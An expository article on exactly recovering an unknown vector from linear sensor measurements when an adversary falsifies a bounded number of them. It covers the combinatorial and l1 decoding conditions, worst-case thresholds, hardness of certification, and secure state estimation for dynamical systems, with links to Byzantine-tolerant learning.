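# Exact recovery from adversarially corrupted linear measurements: the combinatorial and ℓ1 conditions, from secure state estimation to robust learning

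## Recovering a vector when an attacker falsifies some measurements

Exact recovery from corrupted linear measurements means finding an unknown list of numbers from readings that depend on it linearly, when an attacker has falsified some of the readings. A power grid operator faces this problem when someone tampers with a few meters. *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues, 2026) gives this example, along with routers that report false traffic figures and sensor networks in which an attacker has hijacked some sensors. The same problem arises in machine learning when a central computer combines results from many machines and a few of them send wrong results. Under suitable conditions, a simple computation recovers the unknown numbers exactly, however large the false readings are.

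### The model and the attacker

Let x be the unknown vector, a list of n real numbers, and let there be p sensors. If nobody has tampered with sensor i, it reports a weighted sum of the unknowns, c_i·x, where c_i is a known list of n weights. Suppose x holds the temperatures of two rooms. A thermometer in the first room has the weights (1, 0), and a thermometer in a duct that mixes air equally from both rooms has the weights (½, ½). The lists of weights, stacked as rows, form the p × n measurement matrix C, and the receiver gets

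y = Cx + e.

The attack vector e contains what the attacker adds to the measurements. Its entry e_i is zero if sensor i is not attacked and can be any real number if it is. This also covers an attacker who replaces a reading, since making sensor i report 7 is the same as setting e_i = 7 − c_i·x. The receiver knows y and C, but not x, e, or which sensors are attacked. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) point out in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that falsifying data on the link between sensor and receiver has the same effect as tampering with the sensor itself.

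Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, formally define the attacker's powers. The attacker knows the system's true state, the equations that govern it and the defence. The attacker chooses which sensors to corrupt, keeps to that choice for the period considered, and can set their errors to any values, with no limit on size, statistics or timing. The only limit is on the number of attacked sensors, written q below. The attacker can also coordinate the false values so that they support one another. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, grant the same powers to malicious machines in a learning system, which can collaborate and have access to what the honest machines send and the rule the central computer applies. ("Byzantine" is the computer-science term for a component that may behave in any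 way at all.) Such an attacker is deliberately stronger than most real ones. A method that withstands this attacker also copes with a broken sensor, because the attacker could have produced the same errors.

Recovery requires a limit on how many sensors the attacker can corrupt. The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) explains why by counting equations and unknowns. The readings supply p equations, while the unknowns are the n entries of x and the p entries of e. Each extra sensor adds one equation and one unknown, so there are always n more unknowns than equations. Assuming that most entries of e are zero makes up for the missing equations. The survey calls this the only practical assumption available and justifies it by noting that large systems spread their sensors widely and attackers have limited resources. This is a judgement about attackers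 that no theorem can establish. If the attacker captures q + 1 sensors, guarantees that assume at most q no longer apply.

The support of a vector v, written supp(v), is the set of positions where v is not zero, and a vector with a small support is sparse. The ℓ0 count of v is the size of its support, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For example, e = (0, 0, 0, −3, 1000) has support {4, 5}, ℓ0 count 2 and ℓ1 norm 1003. The attacker's cap applies to the ℓ0 count, so the attacker can still raise the last entry to a million, which increases the ℓ1 norm to 1,000,003 but leaves the ℓ0 count at 2.

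A decoder is any rule that turns the received readings into an estimate of x. Following Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, q attacks are correctable if some decoder returns the exact x for every x, every set of at most q attacked sensors and every choice of false values. The definition covers the worst case because an attacker who knows the decoder will choose an attack that makes it fail, however rare such attacks are. The ℓ0 decoder picks the x that disagrees with the fewest readings, and the ℓ1 decoder picks the x that minimises the sum of the absolute disagreements.

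### One unknown, five sensors

The smallest useful case has one unknown and five sensors that all measure it directly, so C is a column of five ones. *Online Learning with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Reiffers-Masson and Thoppe, 2023) uses this case to explain why its method works. Let the unknown be the temperature of a room, with a true value of 20 degrees.

Without an attack, all five thermometers show 20, so their average is 20. If an attacker makes the fifth one show 1020, the average becomes 220. In general, adding an error e_5 to the fifth reading changes the average to 20 + e_5/5, which the attacker can push as far as they like in either direction. To make the average exactly 35, they set the fifth reading to 5 × 35 − 80 = 95, where 80 is the sum of the four honest readings. They need to know that sum to hit an exact target. Unequal weights do not help, because Blanchard and colleagues prove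 that a single malicious participant can force any result it wants from a weighted sum with nonzero weights. Giving the attacked sensor a weight of zero would solve the problem, but the receiver would have to know which sensor that is.

By contrast, the median (the middle reading when all five are sorted) stays exactly right even if the attacker controls two thermometers. The other three still read 20. If both false readings are high, the sorted list might be 20, 20, 20, 95, 1000. If both are low, the three 20s come last, and if one is low and one is high, the 20s are in the middle. The third reading is 20 in every case.

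If the room is at 20 degrees and the attacker sets three of the five thermometers to 50, the receiver gets 20, 20, 50, 50, 50, and the median is 50. The same readings would arise if the room were at 50 degrees and the attacker had set two thermometers to 20. A decoder gives one answer for each list of readings, so every decoder, including the median, is wrong in at least one of these two situations. If the attacker may control three sensors, the receiver can conclude only that the temperature is either 20 or 50.

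*Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2004) uses the same idea to show that no choice of C can guarantee recovery when half the readings are corrupted. An attacker can replace half of one vector's true readings with those of a different vector, and both vectors then explain the resulting list equally well. An attack on q of p sensors is therefore correctable only if q < p/2, which limits q to two when there are five sensors.

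### Why the median is the ℓ1 decoder

For this C the ℓ1 decoder looks for the number x̂ that minimises

f(x̂) = |y_1 − x̂| + |y_2 − x̂| + … + |y_5 − x̂|.

Except at the readings, the slope of f equals the number of readings below x̂ minus the number above it. So f falls while more readings lie above x̂ than below, rises once more lie below, and reaches its minimum at the median reading.

A second explanation of why it tolerates two false readings carries over to larger problems. Suppose x̂ moves away from the true value, 20, by a distance d. The three honest terms each rise from zero to d, which adds 3d to the sum. Each of the two false terms can shrink by at most d, because moving x̂ by d brings it at most d closer to any point. The sum therefore rises by at least 3d − 2d = d. For example, with false readings of 95 and 1000, f(20) is 75 + 980 = 1055 and f(21) is 3 + 74 + 979 = 1056. With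 three attacked sensors, the sum can fall instead, because the honest terms add only 2d and the false ones can subtract up to 3d. If all three false readings are 50, the sum is 90 at the true value and 60 at the false one.

The average also minimises a sum, but the disagreements are squared. Each reading therefore pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance from it. If the estimate is 20, a reading of 1020 pulls a hundred times as hard as a reading of 30. In a sum of absolute values, each reading pulls equally hard at any distance. Ganesh and colleagues use this property in a learning algorithm, so a malicious participant can at most reverse the direction of a single update step, whatever number it sends. In their simulation with five participants, the algorithm converged to the right value against two adversaries and diverged against three.

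The ℓ0 decoder gives the same answers in this example. With two false readings, the value 20 disagrees with at most two thermometers and every other value disagrees with at least three, so the decoder returns 20, as a majority vote would. Neither decoder requires q as an input. With several unknowns, the two decoders can give different answers, so the theory has two recovery conditions, a combinatorial one for whether any decoder can recover the vector and a stricter one for whether the ℓ1 decoder does.

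### Attacks, noise and bounded disturbances

Most established methods for handling imperfect sensors assume that errors are either random or bounded. If each of p thermometers has an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of their readings has a typical error of σ/√p, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. If the errors are instead bounded, so that no thermometer is off by more than half a degree, the true temperature lies within half a degree of every reading. The receiver then has an interval guaranteed to contain the true temperature, even though every reading may be wrong.

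Robust control assumes that disturbances are bounded, and stochastic control assumes that they follow a probability model. Fawzi and colleagues make neither assumption, arguing that an attacker has no reason to respect them. Similar assumptions have persisted in work on keeping a system safe under sensor attack. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* that earlier studies assumed the false signal was bounded, random, or generated by a particular strategy.

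Exact recovery is possible even when an attacker changes up to q of the p measurements by any amount, because at least p − q of the equations y_i = c_i·x still hold exactly, although the receiver does not know which ones. Noise of only half a degree in every measurement prevents exact recovery, because it makes every equation slightly wrong and no selection of them gives the exact answer.

Whether q false measurements can be corrected depends only on C and q, not on the size of the errors. Two different candidates x_a and x_b can both explain the measurements only if Cx_a + e_a = Cx_b + e_b, where e_a and e_b each have at most q nonzero entries. If we multiply both candidates and both error vectors by the same nonzero constant, the equation still holds and the nonzero entries stay in the same positions. So if no such pair exists with small errors, none exists with large errors either.

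The number of attacks that can be corrected depends on C, although this doesn't show when there is only one unknown. Halder and colleagues give an example with two unknowns and five sensors, three of which measure the first unknown and two the second. If the attacker controls one sensor and the last two report 0 and 1, one of those readings is false, but there is no way to tell which from the data. The attack can't be corrected, even though it affects well under half of the sensors, because only two sensors measure the second unknown.

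In practice, honest sensors are also noisy, so recovery is no longer exact. Suppose the three honest thermometers read 19.8, 20.1 and 20.3. The median of all five readings still lies between 19.8 and 20.3, whatever the other two thermometers read. Blanchard and colleagues cite the general fact that the median of more than 2q numbers, at most q of them false, always lies within the range of the honest ones. The attacker can choose where in that range the estimate falls but cannot push it outside.

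### Three research traditions

Three research communities study this model, with different aims. The first was coding over the real numbers, where a sender encodes x as a longer vector Cx so that the receiver can correct errors, and is free to design C for that purpose. In this language, the five thermometers are a repetition code. Candes and Tao's paper is the starting point for the ℓ1 decoder, and the field is still active because some computing hardware multiplies vectors by matrices in analog circuits. In that setting, as *On the Height Profile of Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (Roth, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, errors below one threshold are tolerable and the task is to locate or detect outliers above another threshold.

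Secure control, in the tradition of Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, uses the same decoding idea. The physical plant determines the matrix, so the designer can't choose it freely, but the decoder can use the way the plant changes over time.

The third tradition is learning with malicious participants. Blanchard and colleagues study a server that trains a model from gradients, which are vectors that indicate how to adjust the model's parameters. Each honest machine sends only a random estimate of the true gradient, so the usual goal is convergence over many rounds. *ProDiGy* (2025), a method for training on data that stays with its owners, assumes an adversary that is no weaker: just under half the participants can be malicious, with full knowledge and freedom to collude. Ganesh and colleagues connect this tradition to the other two through an algorithm that relies on the ℓ1 condition from secure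 control.

### Notation

Candes and Tao call the measurement matrix A, but control theorists use A for a system's dynamics. Different papers write the limit on attacks as q, s, f or m. The symbols below keep the same meaning throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the unknown vector, with n entries |
| C | the known p × n measurement matrix |
| c_i | row i of C: the weights with which sensor or worker i combines the unknowns |
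| y | the p readings that the receiver gets |
| e | the attack vector: zero on honest sensors, arbitrary on attacked ones |
| K | the set of attacked sensors |
| q | the largest number of sensors the attacker can control |
| supp(v) | the positions at which v is not zero |
| z | any nonzero vector with n entries, usually the difference between two candidates for x |
| A | the matrix that carries a system's state from one time step to the next |

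## A fixed set of measurements: error correction over the real numbers

If the sensors report only once, the receiver has to recover x from a single list of p readings, which is the coding problem of Candes and Tao. The five thermometers withstood two attacks because they all measured the same temperature, so a different temperature would have changed all five readings. For a general matrix C, how many attacks the readings can withstand depends on the smallest number of them that can change when x changes.

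### When any decoder can succeed

Take two candidates for the unknown vector that differ by z. Their true readings differ by Cz, so supp(Cz) lists the sensors whose readings distinguish the two candidates. The combinatorial condition is that this list is always long enough:

for every nonzero z, Cz has more than 2q nonzero entries.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that q attacks are correctable exactly when this condition holds.

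To see that the condition is necessary, suppose that some nonzero z changes at most 2q readings. Split the sensors in supp(Cz) into two groups, L_a and L_b, with at most q sensors in each. In the first case, the unknown vector is 0, and the attacker replaces the readings in L_a, which are all zero, with the entries of Cz. In the second case, the unknown vector is z, and the attacker replaces the readings in L_b with zeros. Either way, the receiver gets the entries of Cz on L_a and zeros everywhere else, so every decoder is wrong in at least one case, as with three attacked thermometers out of five.

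In the earlier example of two unknowns and five sensors, the condition fails for q = 1 because z = (0, 1) changes only the two readings of the second unknown.

For the converse, suppose that q attacks are not correctable. Then two different vectors x_a and x_b must fit the same list of readings, because otherwise a decoder could look up the only x that fits each list. So Cx_a + e_a = Cx_b + e_b, where e_a and e_b each have at most q nonzero entries. Let z = x_a − x_b. Then Cz = e_b − e_a, which has at most 2q nonzero entries, so the condition fails.

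Equivalently, C must still have rank n after any 2q of its rows are deleted. If the remaining rows had lower rank, some nonzero z would give zero on all of them, so Cz could be nonzero only on the 2q deleted rows.

The ℓ0 decoder succeeds whenever the condition holds. The true x disagrees with at most q readings, because the attacker controls at most q sensors. Any other candidate predicts values that differ from the true ones on more than 2q sensors. More than q of those sensors are unattacked, so the candidate disagrees with more than q readings. Therefore, no decoder can guarantee correcting more attacks than the ℓ0 decoder does.

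### Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors

Sometimes the receiver only needs to know whether someone has tampered with the readings. Assume that C has rank n, so that the readings determine x when there is no attack. An attack then goes unnoticed only if the false readings are what some other vector x + z would have produced, which means e = Cz. The receiver can therefore detect every attack on up to q sensors exactly when Cz has more than q nonzero entries for every nonzero z, while correcting every such attack requires more than 2q nonzero entries.

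Let d be the smallest number of nonzero entries that Cz can have when z is not zero. The receiver can detect up to d − 1 attacks and correct up to (d − 1)/2, rounded down. With five thermometers, d = 5, so the receiver can detect four attacks and correct two. In the example with two unknowns, d = 2, so the receiver can detect one attack but correct none.

More than q nonzero entries would be enough for correction if the receiver knew which q sensors the attacker controlled, because it could delete those rows and solve the remaining equations. The threshold is 2q rather than q because the receiver doesn't know which sensors are attacked.

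### How many attacks a generic matrix corrects

For almost every matrix, the number of correctable attacks depends only on p and n. Suppose that any n rows of C are linearly independent. A nonzero z can then give zero on at most n − 1 rows, because n independent equations of the form c_i·z = 0 would force z to be zero. So Cz has at least p − n + 1 nonzero entries. Some z attains this minimum, since n − 1 equations in n unknowns always have a nonzero solution. Hence d = p − n + 1, and the requirement d > 2q becomes

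q ≤ (p − n)/2.

No other p × n matrix can do better, because for any C some nonzero z gives zero on n − 1 chosen rows.

A choice of n rows is linearly dependent only if its determinant is zero. The determinant is a polynomial in the entries of C and is not zero everywhere, so it vanishes only on a set of volume zero. There are finitely many ways to choose n rows, so if the entries of C are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, every choice of n rows is linearly independent with probability one. Real sensor networks are often not generic in this sense, because each sensor measures only a few of the unknowns, which leaves many zeros in C. The example above has five rows and two columns and corrects no attacks, although a generic matrix of that size corrects one.

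With twice as many readings as unknowns, the limit is a quarter of the readings. With four times as many it is three eighths, and it approaches one half only as p/n grows. (Sensors that report repeatedly on a changing system can usually avoid this loss.)

### When the ℓ1 decoder succeeds

Because the ℓ1 decoder adds up absolute disagreements, the sizes of the entries of Cz matter to it as well as their number. The ℓ1 condition is that for every nonzero z and every set K of q rows,

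Σ_{i in K} |c_i·z| < Σ_{i not in K} |c_i·z|.

For each z, we only need to check the set K that contains the q largest values of |c_i·z|. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the ℓ1 decoder corrects q attacks exactly when this condition holds.

The proof that the condition is sufficient extends the thermometer argument. Let K be a set of q sensors that includes all the attacked ones, and compare the true x with another candidate x + z. Outside K, every term of the sum is zero at x and |c_i·z| at x + z. Inside K, a term can shrink by at most |c_i·z|. Moving from x to x + z therefore increases the total by at least the right-hand side of the condition minus the left-hand side, which is positive, so the true x is the only minimiser.

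Conversely, suppose that the condition fails for some z and K. Let the true vector be 0, and let the attacker make the sensors in K report c_i·z. The sum of absolute disagreements equals the left-hand side at the true vector and the right-hand side at z. The right-hand side is no larger, so z fits at least as well as the true vector. A tie counts as a failure because the sum then does not distinguish the true vector from z.

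The ℓ1 condition implies the combinatorial one, as it must if no decoder can outperform the ℓ0 decoder. Suppose Cz has at most 2q nonzero entries for some nonzero z, and let K contain the q entries largest in absolute value. At most q nonzero entries lie outside K, and none is larger in absolute value than any entry in K. The sum of absolute values outside K therefore cannot exceed the sum inside, which violates the ℓ1 condition.

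The advantage of the ℓ1 decoder is that a computer can find its answer efficiently. Candes and Tao introduce an extra variable t_i for each reading and solve

minimise t_1 + … + t_p subject to −t_i ≤ y_i − c_i·x̂ ≤ t_i for every i.

The two inequalities make t_i at least the absolute disagreement with reading i, and minimisation lowers it to that value. The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program with n + p variables and 2p inequalities, which standard software solves in polynomial time. The estimator is much older than linear programming. Karmalkar and Price (2018), in *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*, trace it to Boscovich and Laplace in the eighteenth century, before least squares.

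### Four sensors that separate the two conditions

Suppose there are two unknowns and four sensors, which measure the first unknown, the second unknown, their sum and their difference. The rows of C are then (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Any two of these rows are independent, so Cz has at least three nonzero entries for every nonzero z, and an attack on any one sensor can be corrected.

The ℓ1 condition fails for q = 1. For z = (1, 1), the four values |c_i·z| are 1, 1, 2 and 0. If K contains only the third sensor, the sums inside and outside K are both 2, so the strict inequality fails.

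An attacker can exploit this tie. Suppose both unknowns are 0 and the attacker makes the third sensor report 100. At the true vector (0, 0), only the third sensor disagrees, so the total disagreement is 100. At (50, 50), the first two sensors each disagree by 50 and the other two agree, so the total is again 100. Every point on the line between the two vectors gives the same total, and a solver may return any of them. A larger false reading makes the line longer. The ℓ0 decoder returns (0, 0) because it disagrees with only one reading, while every other candidate disagrees with at least two.

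Dividing the last two rows by √2 solves the problem. For z = (1, 1) the four values become 1, 1, √2 and 0, and √2 is less than 2, the sum of the other three. The condition now holds for every nonzero z. For the third sensor, this is because |z_1 + z_2|/√2 is smaller than |z_1| + |z_2|, and similar inequalities cover the other three sensors. With the same attack, the total is about 70.7 at (0, 0) and 100 at (50, 50).

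The receiver can make this repair without changing the sensors by dividing the last two readings by √2 before decoding. The attacker can still give one reading any value. Scaling a row by a nonzero number doesn't change which entries of Cz are zero, so it doesn't affect the combinatorial condition or the ℓ0 decoder. It does change the weight the ℓ1 decoder gives to a sensor's disagreement, so a careless choice of units can do harm. If one of the five thermometers reports in hundredths of a degree and the receiver uses its readings unscaled, its row is 100 while the others are 1. An attacker who controls that thermometer can then determine the ℓ1 estimate alone, because its weight of 100 exceeds the other four's total of 4.

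Scaling also affects how far small errors in honest readings can move the ℓ1 estimate. When the ℓ1 condition holds, the gap between its two sides has a positive minimum over all unit vectors z. Dividing this minimum by p gives the margin η. If no honest reading is off by more than α, each honest term grows by at least |c_i·z| − 2α when the candidate moves from x to x + z. The same argument as before then puts the ℓ1 estimate within 2α/η of x. For the four rescaled sensors, the minimum gap is √2 − 1, so η is about 0.10 and the bound is about 19α. For the original rows, the minimum gap is zero, so there is no bound.

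In *Highly Robust Error Correction by Convex Programming*, Candès and Randall (2006) use modified convex programs that fit the small errors separately from the gross ones. In simulations with twice as many readings as unknowns, the programs could correct arbitrary errors in 15% of the readings. The mean squared error was then usually less than three times what least squares would achieve if there were no gross errors.

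### The nullspace property

Another way to decode is to find the attack vector first. Let F be a matrix with p − n independent rows such that FC = 0. Multiplying the readings by F removes the unknown vector:

Fy = FCx + Fe = Fe.

For the four original sensors, F can have the rows (1, 1, −1, 0) and (1, −1, 0, −1). These rows check that the first reading plus the second equals the third, and that the first minus the second equals the fourth. If an attacker adds a to a single reading, the two checks give (a, a), (a, −a), (−a, 0) or (0, −a), depending on which sensor was attacked. These four patterns lie on different lines through the origin, so the checks reveal both the sensor and the size of the error.

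The task is now to find a vector e with few nonzero entries from fewer equations than unknowns. Compressed sensing, a field of signal processing that reconstructs sparse signals from few measurements, studies the same problem. Candes and Tao show that minimising the ℓ1 norm of e subject to Fe = Fy is equivalent to running the ℓ1 decoder on the original readings.

The nullspace of F, the set of vectors v with Fv = 0, consists exactly of the vectors Cz. Replacing Cz by v in the ℓ1 condition gives the nullspace property: for every nonzero v in the nullspace and every set K of q positions, the sum of |v_i| over K is smaller than the sum over the positions outside K. A nonzero vector in the nullspace gives the coefficients of a linear dependence among the columns of F, so the combinatorial condition requires the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, known as the spark of F, to exceed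 2q.

This theory predates both Candes and Tao's paper and its use in secure control. Candes and Tao credit Donoho and Huo (2001) with the groundbreaking work on when the ℓ0 and ℓ1 solutions coincide, followed by Donoho and Elad, Elad and Bruckstein, and Gribonval and Nielsen. For matrices F built from two orthonormal bases, these early results allowed at most about 0.914√(p/2) errors, or about 20 when p = 1,000 readings. The tolerable fraction shrinks as p grows, whereas Candes and Tao wanted to correct a constant fraction.

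They did so with a condition called restricted isometry. For a given S, let δ_S be the smallest number such that

(1 − δ_S)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Fv‖² ≤ (1 + δ_S)‖v‖²

for every v with at most S nonzero entries, where ‖v‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. A small δ_S means that F nearly preserves the length of sparse vectors. If δ_{2q} < 1, no nonzero vector with 2q or fewer nonzero entries lies in the nullspace, which is the combinatorial condition. Candes and Tao prove that the ℓ1 decoder corrects q attacks if δ_q + δ_{2q} + δ_{3q} < 1.

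Restricted isometry is sufficient but not necessary. Multiplying F on the left by an invertible matrix can make δ_S much larger, but it doesn't change the nullspace of F, so the ℓ1 decoder performs just as well. The guarantees that Candes and Tao derived for Gaussian matrices, whose entries are independent normal random numbers, were also very weak. With four times as many readings as unknowns, they covered fewer than four errors in 10,000 readings. In their experiments at that ratio, the decoder recovered x every time with up to about 34% of the readings corrupted. With twice as many readings as unknowns, it did so with up to about 17% corrupted.

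### The worst case for large Gaussian matrices

These experiments placed the errors at random positions, whereas an attacker who knows C can choose the positions that do the most damage. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding*, found the exact limit in this worst case when C is a Gaussian matrix with many more rows than columns. The ℓ1 decoder corrects every attack on fewer than about 23.9% of the readings, with overwhelming probability over the choice of C. Above that fraction, an attacker can almost always make a false vector of their choice fit better than the true one.

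The number comes from considering a fixed z of length one, for which the entries of Cz are independent standard normal draws. The attacker does best to take the sensors with the largest |c_i·z|, and the ℓ1 condition fails once these account for half of the sum of all |c_i·z|. In a large sample, the draws whose absolute value exceeds t account for a share e^(−t²/2) of the sum of absolute values. This share is one half when t = √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, and about 23.9% of standard normal draws are at least that far from zero. Karmalkar and Price write the threshold as 2(1 − Φ(√(2 ln 2))), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below t.

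Because the ℓ1 condition must hold for every z at once, Dwork and colleagues cover the unit sphere with a finite set of points whose number grows exponentially with n. The chance that the condition fails at a given point falls exponentially with p, so a large enough ratio p/n makes a failure anywhere unlikely. Their proof requires a ratio of roughly 2π divided by the cube of the distance to the threshold, or about 6,300 readings per unknown for attacks on 13.9% of the readings. Karmalkar and Price reduce the dependence from the cube to the square, with a constant they do not specify.

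Dwork and colleagues also prove how much the decoder gains when the attacker is weaker:

| How the errors arise | Share of readings the ℓ1 decoder tolerates |
|---|---|
| The attacker knows C and chooses positions and values | up to about 23.9% |
| The positions are fixed without knowledge of C, but the values are arbitrary | any share below 50% |
| The positions are fixed without knowledge of C, and the values are random and symmetric around zero | any share below 100% |

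They suggest that this explains why earlier experiments had looked better than their theorem. One had reported recovery with nearly 30% of the readings corrupted when p = 2n. This could not hold in the worst case, because under the combinatorial limit no decoder can guarantee recovery from attacks on more than 25% of the readings when p = 2n. The first row of the table is the relevant one for security.

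When p is much larger than n, the ℓ0 decoder tolerates attacks on almost half of the readings, about twice as many as the ℓ1 decoder. The ℓ1 decoder tolerates fewer because, with a Gaussian matrix, a change in x affects some readings much more than others, and the attacker picks the ones that change most. With identical thermometers, every reading changes by the same amount, and both decoders reach one half. Giving all Gaussian rows the same length hardly helps when n is large, because their lengths are already nearly equal and the sensors whose readings change most are different for each z.

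Karmalkar and Price left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm could withstand attacks on any fraction of the readings below one half. They cite work showing that minimising the sum of |y_i − c_i·x̂|^r with r below 1 raises the threshold for Gaussian matrices, but makes the problem non-convex. They also show that the 23.9% threshold still holds when x has only k nonzero entries and there are far fewer readings than unknowns. The decoder then minimises the sum of |y_i − c_i·x̂| under a limit on the ℓ1 norm of x̂, and the number of readings it needs grows like k log(n/k).

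### Why the conditions are hard to check

An obvious way to run the ℓ0 decoder is to guess which sensors the attacker controls, delete them, and test whether the remaining equations are consistent. The number of guesses grows very quickly. Cho, Mishra and Xu (2016), in *Computable performance guarantees for compressed sensing*, count about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 positions out of 100. ℓ0 decoding is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. This does not prove that the running time must be exponential, and fast algorithms may still exist for particular kinds of matrices.

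Checking the combinatorial condition is also NP-hard. Researchers had long assumed this, and Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012) proved it in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*. Their proof uses the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains k points that are all connected to one another. They build a matrix with one column for each connection in the network. No set of fewer than k(k − 1)/2 columns is dependent, and some set of exactly that size is dependent if and only if the network contains such a group. A fast method for computing the spark would therefore also solve the clique problem, which is NP-complete. Even deciding whether a matrix is generic, with every n rows independent, is hard in the same sense, although almost all matrices are generic.

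Let α_q be the largest share of the total |v_1| + … + |v_p| that q entries of a nonzero nullspace vector v can hold. The ℓ1 condition holds exactly when α_q < 1/2. Tillmann and Pfetsch prove that computing α_q is NP-hard by showing that it is hard to decide whether α_q is below 1. A share of 1 means that some nonzero Cz has at most q nonzero entries, so this is the problem of checking whether the receiver can detect q attacks. They left open the complexity of deciding whether α_q is below 1/2, which is the ℓ1 condition itself. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) proves, by a reduction from the spark problem, that checking restricted isometry instead is also NP-hard.

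### Certificates for a particular matrix

A single vector z and set K that violate the ℓ1 condition are enough to show that it fails, but showing that it holds requires a bound on α_q that covers every z and every K. This is easy for a single attack (q = 1). For each sensor i, a linear program finds the largest possible value of |c_i·z| when the absolute values of all the readings add up to at most 1, and the condition holds if all p of these maxima are below 1/2. For any fixed q, the number of sets to check grows polynomially with p, but checking them all soon becomes impractical.

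The cheapest general certificate uses the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine of the angle between two columns of F. Scale the columns f_i to length one, and take any v in the nullspace. Then v_i f_i equals minus the sum of the other terms v_j f_j. Taking the inner product of both sides with f_i shows that |v_i| is at most μ times the sum of the other absolute values, so no entry holds more than a share μ/(1 + μ) of the total. Hence α_q is at most qμ/(1 + μ), and the ℓ1 decoder corrects q attacks if

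q < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

In the four-sensor example, the columns of F are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Scaling the first two to length one has the same effect on the nullspace, up to a common factor, as dividing the last two rows of C by √2. The coherence is then 1/√2, so the bound on q is about 1.2, which certifies that the rescaled sensors correct one attack. Coherence is usually much less informative for larger matrices. Tillmann and Pfetsch note that the number of errors it certifies is often too small to be useful.

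More accurate bounds require more computation. According to Cho and colleagues, earlier methods based on linear and semidefinite programming could certify recovery from at most on the order of √p attacks, although the number that can be corrected may grow in proportion to p. Their method computes the largest share that each set of l positions can hold, where l is smaller than q, and combines the results into an upper bound on α_q. With l = 1, the bound is the sum of the q largest single shares. In their experiments, l = 2 or 3 already gave better bounds than the earlier methods.

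Cho and colleagues then use these bounds in a tree search that computes α_q exactly. The search discards families of sets whose upper bound is too low to matter, and it keeps a running upper and lower bound on α_q. It can stop as soon as the upper bound falls below 1/2, which proves the ℓ1 condition, or the lower bound reaches 1/2, which disproves it. In their tests, it ran about 40 to 8,000 times faster than an exhaustive search, but in the worst case it may still have to examine nearly every set. When a certificate is inconclusive, the matrix may still satisfy the ℓ1 condition. The receiver may then know that q attacks are correctable for almost all matrices of that size but be unable to confirm it for the matrix in use.

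## Sensors observing a changing system: the result of Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi

The sensors on a vehicle or in a chemical plant take repeated measurements, and physical laws link each one to the next. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, mention an attack on the speed measurements of anti-lock brakes that can make drivers lose control. A car's speed cannot jump arbitrarily between two readings, so a false value may conflict with correct readings taken a moment later.

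Fawzi and colleagues model such a system in discrete time steps:

x(t+1) = Ax(t), y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t).

The vector x(t) is the state, a list of n numbers that fully describes the system at time t, such as a vehicle's position and speed. The n × n matrix A turns each state into the next. The receiver knows A and C. Because x(t) = A^t x(0), it only has to find the initial state x(0). If an operator also applies known inputs, such as a throttle setting, the receiver can compute their effect on the readings and subtract it.

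The set K of attacked sensors is fixed, so e_i(t) = 0 at all times for every sensor i outside K, but the false values at sensors in K can change at every step.

### The condition over several time steps

The history of a sensor is the list of its readings over T steps. If the system starts at z and nobody interferes, the history of sensor i is

h_i(z) = (c_i·z, c_i·Az, …, c_i·A^(T−1)z).

Two candidates for the initial state that differ by z produce different true histories at sensor i only if h_i(z) is not zero. This happens when i belongs to at least one of the sets supp(Cz), supp(CAz) and so on. Fawzi and colleagues prove that q attacks are correctable after T steps exactly when, for every nonzero z,

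|supp(Cz) ∪ supp(CAz) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)z)| > 2q,

where the bars count the sensors in the union. With T = 1, this is the combinatorial condition for a fixed matrix, and the proof is the same with whole histories in place of single readings. The condition uses a union because an attacker who controls a sensor controls its entire history. Falsifying 25 readings from one sensor uses up no more of the attacker's limit than falsifying one.

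A small example shows how much this can help. Five numbers are arranged on a ring, and at each step every number moves to the next place. A separate sensor reads the number in each place, so n = p = 5 and C is the identity matrix.

From a single snapshot, the receiver cannot correct or even detect an attack. Only one sensor reads each number, so the receiver cannot tell a false value in the third place from a true one. If the initial numbers are 4, 7, 1, 0 and 2, then over five steps the first sensor reads 4, 2, 0, 1, 7 and the second reads 7, 4, 2, 0, 1. Every sensor reads all five numbers in an order that the receiver knows, so each sensor's history alone gives a full value for x(0). If the attacker controls two sensors, the other three still agree, and the receiver can recover the initial state by majority vote.

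After T steps, T different sensors have read each number, so the smallest possible union contains T sensors. One attack is therefore correctable after three steps, and two attacks after five. If the numbers did not move, A would be the identity matrix, every sensor would repeat its first reading, and further steps would not make more attacks correctable.

### Limits on time and on the number of attacks

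Waiting longer than n steps never increases the number of correctable attacks. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, A^n is a weighted sum of I, A, …, A^(n−1). If the first n entries of a sensor's history h_i(z) are zero, the next entry is therefore zero, and so are all later ones. Steps after the first n add no sensors to the union.

The union contains at most p sensors, so the condition requires 2q < p. The largest whole number q that satisfies this is ⌈p/2 − 1⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. It is 2 for five sensors and 9 for twenty. In the abstract of their paper's 2014 journal version, Fawzi and colleagues write that recovery is impossible if "more than half the sensors" are attacked, but it is also impossible if exactly half are.

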